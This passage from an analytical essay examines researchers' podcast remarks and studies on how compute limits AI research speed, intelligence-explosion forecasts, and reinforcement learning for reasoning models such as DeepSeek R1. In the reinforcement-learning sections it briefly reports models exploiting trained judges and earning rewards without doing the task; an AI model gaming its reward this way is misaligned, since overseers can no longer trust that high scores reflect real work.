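| Small tests can mislead in both directions (Douglas, Schulman) | Mismatched salience | Compare ideas at several sizes and look at the trend |
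| The best researchers run small experiments very fast (Douglas) | Mismatched salience | Simplify code and shorten the wait for results |
| Sensing which trends will last and which ideas are beautiful (Douglas, Sutskever) | Ostensive | Very little without working alongside such people |
| Test sizes and survival rates at Google (not given) | Concealed | Nothing |
| A possible way to make models learn more efficiently (Sutskever) | Concealed | Nothing, beyond knowing that he thinks he has one |

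The last row is based on a report in The Decoder (2025) that Sutskever has ideas on the subject but says people can no longer discuss such things freely. The useful disclosures are all cases of mismatched salience, and they are fairly general. A university group could immediately follow the advice about testing at several sizes, but it would still have to find out for itself which sizes are informative.

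Schulman told Patel that good post-training takes "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge", which makes it hard for a new company to copy quickly. He thought competitors could partly make up for lacking this knowledge by training on the outputs of another company's models.

The table has no examples of unrecognised knowledge because guests can't report it, but Wen and colleagues found one through a systematic search. Several papers on new optimizers had trained their AdamW baselines with a learning rate copied from the published GPT-3 recipe. Changing that one number made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, as large a gain as many of the new optimizers were supposed to provide. Schulman had told Patel that researchers have an incentive to make the methods they compare against look worse, and copying the old learning rate had that effect here, whether or not anyone intended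 it.

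## How much does compute limit the speed of AI research?

Testing an idea at several model sizes takes chips at every step, so a lab with more chips can test more ideas. It is harder to say how much faster its models would improve. In March 2024, Douglas estimated that the Gemini programme would progress five times faster with ten times the compute, but an error soon entered the arithmetic.

### Five times faster with ten times the compute

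On hearing the guess, Patel replied: "Elasticity of 0.5. Wait, that's insane." An elasticity, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If the elasticity has a constant value e, then multiplying compute by k multiplies the speed of progress by

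k^e

For ten times the compute to give five times the speed, 10^e has to equal 5, so e is log10(5), or about 0.70. Patel probably just divided five by ten. An elasticity of 0.5 would mean that speed grows as the square root of compute, and ten times the chips would make the programme only 3.2 times faster. The gap widens for larger changes:

| Change in compute | Speed if e = 0.5 | Speed if e = 0.70 |
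|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.71 times | 0.62 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 5 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 25 times |

Still, Patel's slip matters less than the vagueness of Douglas's guess. Douglas was guessing loosely enough that he could have said "three times", which would make the exponent 0.48, or "seven times", which would make it 0.85.

It's also unclear what Douglas was estimating. Patel had asked how much more effective Douglas would be as a researcher with ten times as many chips for experiments. Douglas answered for the whole Gemini programme and said only "compute", which could include the chips that train the main models. Neither said whether the staff would stay the same size, or whether "faster" meant more improvements per year or an earlier date for the next model. A programme that received ten times the chips overnight would also use them less effectively than one that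 had a year to prepare.

Douglas said most labs were "somewhat compute bound" because there were always more experiments to run, and compared this with biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow. He thought a lack of compute and taste held Gemini back more than a lack of engineering did. He asked why labs couldn't simply add hundreds or thousands of people if engineering were the main limit.

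His own answer to that question weakens the argument. He said Google had perhaps 180,000 employees, and that bringing more of them into Gemini's research was a very complex organisational problem. A team that can't use more engineers may be short of chips, but it may also be bad at dividing up the work.

Trenton Bricken pointed out that Douglas was describing Gemini. Bricken's interpretability team at Anthropic wanted to keep hiring engineers, and he called the shortage of them a big bottleneck. That makes sense, because interpretability researchers mostly study already-trained models. Compute can therefore be the main limit for one team and a minor one for another, even at the same lab. Douglas had worked mostly on inference, so his estimate was largely about other people's work.

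### What other researchers said in structured interviews

Three groups have interviewed AI researchers more systematically, with prepared questions and anonymous answers. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the same month as Douglas's interview, is the closest check on what he said. In it, Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, reports on conversations with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies.

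The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each with the same skills as the original but thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips, so they would not reduce the compute available for experiments.

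Most of the five said the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint, and one said experiments were already waiting for compute. Forethought summarises their guesses as progress between 2 and 20 times faster, but the individual answers look rather different. The table shows each researcher's estimated speed-up, which is the time some amount of progress would normally take divided by the time they thought it would take with the extra labour.

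| Researcher | Speed-up over 3–5 years' progress | Speed-up over 10 or more years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2–3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | Not given |
| 3 | Not given | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5–10 |

The figure of 20 comes from one person, who was thinking about 60 years' worth of progress. Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to fade after an initial burst, while Researcher 5 expected it to grow over time.

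They disagreed most about how far a lab could replace large experiments with small ones, the problem that Douglas and Schulman had described to Patel. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental work by 5%, while Researcher 3 thought it would make that work ten times faster.

Five people are a tiny sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interview script may also have raised their guesses. Whenever a researcher named a bottleneck, the interviewer asked whether abundant labour could get around it, and then went through a list of possible gains, such as experiments without bugs.

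*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, draws on open-ended interviews with eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. They said that coding and debugging took much more time than coming up with hypotheses. All eight expected AI to speed up research over the next five years mainly by automating engineering, though their forecasts ranged from modestly better coding assistants to AI that runs experiments from a plain-English description.

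This is compatible with Douglas's view that engineering was less of a limit than compute, because the activity that takes up most of a researcher's day doesn't have to be the one that limits the speed of research. One of Owen's participants thought that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their working time. If the other 40% took as long as before, the researcher would finish projects at most 2.5 times as fast, and any waiting for chips would reduce the gain further. Owen mainly asked when automation would arrive, so the study offers little evidence about how much additional compute would help.

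The largest of the three studies is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* by Field, Douglas (Raymond, not Sholto) and Krueger (2026). The team invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven of them were current or former employees of a frontier lab. Compute came up as a limit on automated AI research in 11 interviews, and data in five.

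Participants raised these limits themselves, so the other 14 may not have thought of compute, or may have found something else more interesting. A scientist at a frontier lab called human time "a very key constraint on progress". Another scientist, who had left a frontier lab, guessed that once AI could do research, $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million of researchers' salaries.

More than four in five of the people Field and colleagues invited did not take part, and ten of the 25 who did came through recommendations or personal contacts. Field alone sorted the answers into themes, and no second person checked them. The count of 11 therefore can't show what share of AI researchers think compute is the limit. All three studies suggest that Douglas's general view was common enough among his peers, but nobody asked them his actual question, so the studies can't confirm the figure of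 five.

### What the guess implies about extra researchers

To compare a guess about chips with a guess about researchers, one needs a formula that contains both. A simple choice is the Cobb–Douglas formula, which economists often use to describe how labour and equipment produce goods:

speed = compute^a × labour^(1−a)

Speed, compute and labour are all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The two exponents add up to 1, so ten times the compute and ten times the labour together give ten times the speed, which economists call constant returns to scale.

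Suppose Douglas's guess gives the right exponent for compute, 0.70. That leaves 0.30 for labour, so 900 times the labour would make research 900^0.30, or about 7.7, times faster. Patel's 0.5 would make it 30 times faster. Forethought's interviewees guessed 2 to 20 times, which on this formula fits Douglas's number better than Patel's version of it. But this is weak support, because any compute exponent between about 0.56 and 0.90 would also give an answer in that range.

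Douglas guesses that ten times the chips with the same staff would make research five times as fast. With constant returns, this implies that the same chips with a tenth of the staff would make it half as fast, which may be easier to judge. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think that AI progress would probably "slow dramatically" if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. If they mean that it would slow by much more than half, either Douglas's guess gives compute too much weight or the assumption of constant returns is wrong.

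The assumption of constant returns could well be wrong, because researchers duplicate each other's work and large teams spend more of their time coordinating. If ten times the chips and ten times the staff together made research only seven times faster, Douglas's guess would leave an exponent of about 0.15 for labour. Research with 900 times the labour would then be only 2.7 times faster.

A more serious problem is that the Cobb–Douglas formula assumes an answer to the question people most want to settle, which is how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 in the formula. If the elasticity is below 1, compute and labour are complements. With a fixed supply of chips, extra researchers then help less and less, and the speed of research has a ceiling. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and a lab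 can keep speeding up by adding labour alone.

The next table applies three formulas that have constant returns and match Douglas's guess exactly. They differ only in the elasticity of substitution, and the numbers are again illustrative.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the compute | Speed with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 5 times | 7.7 times |
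| 1.7 | 5 times | About 120 times |

Douglas's guess was about adding compute, but the three formulas disagree about adding labour. So even if his guess was exactly right, a very large number of AI researchers might less than double the pace of research or might multiply it by more than a hundred. A few minutes later he told Patel that he thought more compute was "a necessary component" of a world in which AI meaningfully speeds up algorithmic progress. This sounds more like he sees compute and labour as complements than as substitutes, but he didn't put a number on it.

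### Two estimates from four labs

One way to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is to look at how labs' purchases respond to prices. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) reason that if a lab can easily replace researchers with chips, it will buy far more chips per researcher when chips become cheaper relative to salaries. If it needs both in fairly fixed proportions, the price change will have little effect on the mix.

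They gathered estimates of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The data run from 2014 to 2024 and give 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then fitted the equation

ln(compute / labour) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The result was 2.58. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. On this estimate the two are strong substitutes, and a limited supply of chips need not stop AI researchers from making progress faster and faster.

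Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the lab's largest models, and these become more expensive as the models grow. The number of such experiments depends on research compute divided by the compute used to train the main models. Chips became much cheaper over the decade, but models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, hiring more researchers doesn't speed up research unless the lab also runs more large experiments.

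The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments reliably predict results for large models. Open research on optimizers and architectures has not settled this in general.

Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate research compute, because no lab publishes its yearly figures. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to all four labs in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments that a lab can run never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong.

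The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, it fell to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes, and therefore a ceiling. They nevertheless describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. With a standard error of 0.10, the lower figure is also compatible with exactly 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. Using only the years from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

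Another problem is that the method assumes a lab can buy as much compute as it wants at the rental price. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem and that the embargo on advanced chips was. A lab in that position might want many more chips per researcher and be unable to get them, so its purchases would reflect American export controls more than how well researchers can replace chips.

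Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to reach the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. His estimate is about the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, whereas Douglas was guessing at the pace of research, so neither figure can be used to confirm the other. But Liang's remark is evidence that a shortage of chips can hold back a lab even when it has money and capable staff.

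Six months later DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests of maths and coding. DeepSeek's success is better evidence about how many chips a lab needs to catch up than about how fast research at the frontier could move with few chips. A lab that is catching up already knows that what it's trying to build is possible, and it can skip many of the experiments that the leader had to run.

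### Could better research make up for a lack of chips?

The argument over these numbers is about what economists and forecasters call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of compute the best objection to this idea, then argues against that objection.

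Forethought is responding to Epoch AI, which had cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research resembled manufacturing and gave equal weight to compute and labour, it could never go more than about six times faster than today on the same chips, however many brilliant AI researchers worked on it. Douglas's guess implies a larger weight for compute, which would lower that limit to less than two times. Nearly all of the guesses from Forethought's interviewees were higher than that, so either the manufacturing figure or Douglas's guess is probably wrong for AI research.

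Forethought finds any ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do. With more labour, a lab could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient, while a factory has few such opportunities. Economists have also mostly studied changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated AI research might change it by a factor of thousands. Their estimates cover firms that hire more workers, not firms whose workers become cleverer or think faster.

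Economists tend to find that firms substitute more between labour and equipment over long periods than over short ones, perhaps because firms need years to reorganise. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks. This is possible, but some of the delay comes from waiting for experiments to finish, which faster thinking would not shorten.

The most interesting argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and algorithmic progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. The number of experiments labs can run would then grow during an intelligence explosion even if the supply of hardware did not.

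But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same improvement cuts the compute needed to train the main model by the same factor. If the lab uses the saved compute to train a more capable model, experiments close to that model's size need as much compute as before, so the lab can't run more of them. The argument works only if experiments at a fixed, older level of capability stay informative.

Forethought argues from history that near-frontier experiments aren't essential to algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer of these experiments than before. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says that it didn't.

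This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because each lab mostly learns from its own experiments. A lab that uses as much compute on experiments as on its main model can always run a thousand experiments, each with a thousandth of the main model's compute, no matter how large that model becomes. The number of large experiments worldwide could fall while every leading lab kept running as many as ever. Labs' yearly spending on experiments would show whether this happened, but Whitfill and Wu had to assume that number.

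In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson also says that a crux of the debate is whether key improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a handful of innovations that help mainly at large scale. If so, an AI workforce limited to small experiments could miss the improvements that matter most. Part of a lab's past "algorithmic" progress would also have come from buying more chips, which made those innovations worthwhile.

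Forethought's view is fairly close to the middle. It thinks the elasticity of substitution is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, so a ceiling may exist but wouldn't have much effect until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. It gives a 10–40% chance that AI will at some point raise effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise. They seem right, since a fair reader of the same arguments could reach an estimate well outside Forethought's range.

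### Evidence from 2026

By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at leading labs, which made the question urgent, but outsiders still had no better measurement of how much compute contributes. METR (2026), which assesses the risks of advanced AI, listed shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments among the things that might stop an acceleration. Its researchers did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

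Two months later, Chan and colleagues described the evidence on compute as "mixed". Citing Whitfill and Wu, they accept that a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but they say it is unclear whether experiments have to. Whitfill is also one of the two METR researchers who wrote the July note, and both he and Wu helped to write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the paper it discusses. These three 2026 publications rest largely on the same 27 observations, so they should not count as independent confirmations that the question is open.

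Chan and colleagues also point out that estimates of how much progress extra research effort brings come from years when compute was growing quickly too. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added compute. If so, the estimates exaggerate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of hardware.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote that paper. Both companies know how much they spend on experiments, yet the paper says "We need more data to settle this question" and urges policymakers to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish almost the same breakdown. Outsiders were still asking for these figures two and a half years after Patel's interview with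 Douglas.

A breakdown for several years would let Whitfill and Wu replace their fixed ratio of one third with actual figures. It would still be imperfect evidence, because a lab's spending also depends on which chips it can get and what its rivals are doing. A more direct test would be to give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials to measure the elasticity of substitution, but a realistic trial would require a frontier lab to give up some valuable chips.

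People who need an exponent on research compute have to assume one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs and assumes an exponent of 0.5. In the model, labs that put half of their compute into research take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they put in only a quarter, they take 22.1 months.

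Using Douglas's 0.70 in Gan's formula, and keeping the 18-month starting point, moves the delayed finish only to 22.8 months. The exponent makes so little difference because Gan assumes that each lab's total compute doubles every six months, so a lab that cuts the share it uses for research soon has as many research chips as before. A rough guess from a podcast may be good enough for this question, but not for predicting what millions of AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips, because formulas that agree with Douglas's guess can give predictions that differ by a factor of 70.

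## What did researchers disclose about reinforcement learning for reasoning?

Between 2024 and 2026, the labs put far more compute into reinforcement learning, especially to teach models to reason by writing long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Researchers discussed this on podcasts throughout the period. Until DeepSeek published a working recipe in January 2025, outsiders could learn something from even a vague remark, because they had never seen the method.

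### Hints before January 2025

In May 2024, Patel told OpenAI's John Schulman that he had seen two public ideas for making models reason better. A lab could have a model try many trains of thought during training and learn to follow those that reached the correct answer, or it could let the finished model use more compute talking to itself. Schulman expected the best results from combining the two.

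Four months later, OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, which combines the two ideas. Schulman was right about the direction, but both ideas were already public and he didn't say that OpenAI was working on such a model. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, later said the company had been developing the idea since 2021.

Schulman said more about compute. He called the split between pre-training and post-training "pretty lopsided" and expected OpenAI to use more compute for post-training. One reason he gave was that a good model's own output is better than most of the web, so at some point it makes more sense for the model to think for itself than to imitate web pages. He gave no figures, but his comments were an early indication that labs would move more compute to post-training.

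On 2 October 2024, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital released an interview with three members of OpenAI's o1 team on its podcast, *Training Data*. By then OpenAI had published two charts of o1's scores on AIME, a maths competition for American high school students. The scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time, but OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes. It also hid the model's chains of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons.

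In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the host asked how o1 worked, acknowledging that his guests were limited in what they could say. Akkaya replied that the o1 models "are trained with RL to be able to think", which OpenAI had already disclosed in its announcement.

The team revealed more when it explained why it came to believe in the method. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models' maths, and a model trained with the new method beat all of the several specialised systems the company had built for this. When the model got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and tried another route, which the team called backtracking. Lightman had doubted that a model that predicts one token at a time would ever do this. Brown said that after long discussions about how to produce such behaviour,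 the team tried letting the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and backtracking appeared almost by itself.

This disclosure could help a competitor because it suggested that developers didn't have to program backtracking into a model or build in the kind of search that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, used to choose its moves. Brown said that search worked well for Go but not for poker, while o1's way of thinking was general. The podcast probably wasn't the source of DeepSeek's success, since DeepSeek published less than four months after the episode came out and had most likely started work before then.

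### The recipe DeepSeek published

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model, meaning one that has only been through pre-training. DeepSeek gave it no human examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded those that reached the correct answer or, for code, passed the tests. The program also rewarded attempts that put their reasoning between the required markers. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned.

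The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in 16 is correct, then ignoring the reward for formatting, that attempt has an advantage of nearly 4 and each of the others about −0.25, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

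R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches, much as Lightman had described. The current version of the paper is longer than the original, so some of these details may have become public only after January 2025.

DeepSeek judged answers with simple rules rather than a trained model because models learned to exploit trained judges during long training runs. It did use trained judges on general requests for R1, the finished product, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It also gave R1 thousands of examples of readable reasoning because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese.

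The method also used much less compute than pre-training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pre-training.

In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, recorded after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, McGrew said that people inside the frontier labs were seeing many refinements to reasoning that outsiders probably no longer saw. He had left OpenAI by then, but when he worked there, he would sometimes read an academic paper and recognise something his colleagues had found long before.

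McGrew gave one example of how easy some improvements had been. The o1 preview couldn't use tools while reasoning, for example to run code, whereas o3 could. OpenAI knew it wanted this while training o1, but took about six months to build and release it. He expected later improvements to be less obvious and progress to slow as the easy ones ran out.

He also explained that labs couldn't teach reasoning by imitation alone because people publish their conclusions but leave out most of their thinking. The web therefore has few full records of how someone solved a problem, so a model has to learn for itself which steps lead to a correct answer.

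### Why a model has to succeed sometimes

Douglas and Bricken returned to the podcast for *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* in May 2025. Douglas had moved to Anthropic, where he was working on scaling reinforcement learning. He told Patel that the biggest change of the past year was that reinforcement learning in language models had "finally worked", though he thought people had shown this conclusively only for maths and competitive programming.

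Douglas attributed the success to clean rewards, which depend closely on whether an answer is correct. Maths answers and software tests give cleaner rewards than human ratings do, though models sometimes earn even these rewards without doing the task. There is no comparable test for a great essay. Douglas thought AI was more likely to help win a Nobel Prize than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel because scientific work contains more steps that someone can check.

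However, this limit can change. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that three OpenAI researchers got a model to gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems by using general reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal proof-checking tools.

Even with a clean reward, Douglas said, "you do need to be able to get reward sometimes in order to learn". Information theory gives a way to measure this. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average at most

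H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits of information. An even chance gives 1 bit, like a coin toss. A result that is nearly certain in advance tells the model very little. The table also shows how often a group of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures, which DeepSeek's algorithm needs in order to learn from correctness.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Most information per attempt | Groups of 16 with mixed results |
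|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | Almost 100% |
| 15.6% | 0.62 bits | 93% |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 1.6% |

At a success rate of one in a thousand, a model needs about 88 attempts to receive one bit of information, and each attempt by R1-Zero could be tens of thousands of tokens long. Bricken pointed out that in pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token. But a bit about whether a long solution was correct may improve a model's maths more than a bit about which word came next on a web page.

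Douglas used the same idea to explain why reinforcement learning works better on language models than it did on earlier systems. In learning curves from around 2017, performance stayed flat for a long time while the system learned the basics, then rose sharply once it began to earn rewards. Most tasks give no reward until the system succeeds. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero avoided part of this problem because one player always wins, so every game provides a signal.

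Pre-training removes most of the flat stretch because the model can already solve some problems. R1-Zero's base model scored 15.6% on AIME before any reinforcement learning (second row of the table), though that is an average, and some questions were probably far out of reach. Douglas thought pre-training also explained reports of models learning from a single example. The model mostly learns from the example to backtrack and to format its answers properly, and it can then start earning rewards with knowledge it already has.

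Labs had spent little on reinforcement learning, even though it seemed to work well. Patel recalled a blog post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the spending at about $1 million, when base models cost hundreds of millions. Douglas compared deciding when to spend more to timing a space mission, where a ship that leaves later with better engines can overtake one that leaves now. He said a lab should get the algorithm right before it spends heavily. A lab can also add reinforcement learning in stages, as OpenAI did when it used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, whereas a serious mistake halfway through pre-training can ruin the run.

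The spending figure and the tenfold increase were already public, so Douglas mainly added the reason. His explanation is sensible, but it may make the labs look more deliberate than they were. McGrew, a former OpenAI executive, said that reasoning spread from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months. Some of those labs may have spent little in 2024 because they were behind, although McGrew has an obvious reason to describe it that way.

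### New abilities or better odds?

Patel also asked about a Tsinghua University study, published a month earlier, that challenged the idea that this training teaches models anything new. The study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), reports that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning paths. In Patel's summary, a base model given enough tries could answer a question as well as the reasoning model.

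If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

As an invented example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 90% of the time but never solves the second. With one try at each problem, its average score has risen from 2% to 45%. With 200 tries at each, the base model has a 98% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only the first. Training has made the model much more reliable on average but narrowed the range of problems it can solve. The Tsinghua team found that this narrowing often happened as training progressed.

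Douglas replied that the study used Llama and Qwen models and probably spent far less compute on reinforcement learning than had gone into training the base models. He thought compute was a decent proxy for how much new knowledge training adds to a model. He pointed out that DeepMind's Go and chess systems had learned through reinforcement learning alone to play better than any human, so nothing inherent in the method prevents it from teaching models new things.

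Douglas admitted that he wasn't sure how much compute the Tsinghua team had used. Even if he was right, his reply shows only that the study couldn't establish a permanent limit, not that more compute would have added new abilities. His comparison with Go is also weaker than it sounds, because the Go systems received a signal from every game, and he had said that language models often lack such a signal.

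Bricken argued that it means little if a model can produce the right answer in some enormous number of tries, since monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce Shakespeare. What matters for real tasks, he said, is getting the model to concentrate on sensible actions.

His point makes the dispute partly about what counts as a new ability. Imagine a solution with five steps, each of which a base model gets right 10% of the time. The model completes the solution about once in 100,000 tries. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time. A strict reader could say that the base model could already produce the solution. But the ability is new in practice to someone who can't check 100,000 answers, because they would have been unlikely to find the solution before the training.

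The example also suggests how training could take a model beyond what its base model can do in practice. A model trained directly on the hard problem would almost never succeed, so it would learn nothing. If it trains on the steps first, it succeeds often enough to learn from the hard problem.

Researchers have since tested longer and more carefully ordered training. NVIDIA's ProRL, which *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) cites, was a long training run. Prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries", according to the title of the 2025 paper about it. In June 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answered yes to the question in the Tsinghua paper's title, at least for training that follows a curriculum, a planned selection or ordering of problems. Khatri and colleagues found that the choice of curriculum mostly changed how efficiently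 a model learned and had little effect on its final performance. However, they measured the average success rate, which may not change much when a model gains a few new abilities.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks, including many in METR's tests, that they couldn't do before with any amount of extra thinking. That counts against the idea that this training only improves a model's odds of succeeding at tasks it could already do. But successive commercial models also differ in their pre-training, so comparing them can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

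The Tsinghua study did find that a model can reliably gain new reasoning patterns through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. DeepSeek used distillation to make several small models better at reasoning. A frontier lab can't rely on it in the same way for its best model, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

### Measuring how the training scales

For pre-training, researchers had published curves that predict the benefit of more compute. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, tried to provide one for reinforcement learning in October 2025, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that the success rate on new problems follows an S-shaped curve:

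R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R0 is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the success rate approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

If B is 1, a model makes 9% of its total gain by a tenth of Cmid, 50% by Cmid, 91% by ten times Cmid and 99% by a hundred times Cmid. The tenfold increases just before and just after Cmid each add 41 percentage points, but the next adds only 8. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the curve looks like a straight line, so someone who saw only that part might expect it to continue.

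The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the curve closely predicted the next 50,000. The result is useful, but the prediction extended to only twice the compute used for the fit, compared with at least 10,000 times for OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast.

They also found that some methods looked better in small runs but did worse in large ones, the same problem Douglas and Schulman had described for pre-training. Many popular adjustments changed only the speed of learning, while others changed the ceiling on performance. For example, when the team used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A lab could easily overlook such a detail and conclude that reinforcement learning had stopped working.

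### Ord's case for poor returns

The same month, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning had nearly run out of gains that took little compute. He based much of the argument on the two charts OpenAI published with o1. The axes had no numbers, but he could see that each chart covered about a hundredfold increase in compute. The AIME score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much thinking, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning.

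The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for thinking, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concluded that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning is worth about as much as 100 times as much thinking. His rounded figures from the o1 charts imply that rising from 20% to 80% takes closer to 4,300 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart, covering o1 and o3, implies about 7,000 times as much. The estimate depends heavily on how the slope is read from the chart, but the exact number matters less than the general pattern.

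Ord also compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pre-training compute by roughly 100. He used estimates that such a step improves a model about as much as letting it think 1,000 times as long. By his rule, getting the same gain from reinforcement learning would require a million times as much of it.

This had not yet been a problem because labs started from a small base. The next table extends Ord's example, in which o1's reinforcement learning needed only 1% as much compute as its pre-training.

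| Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Growth in the total from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
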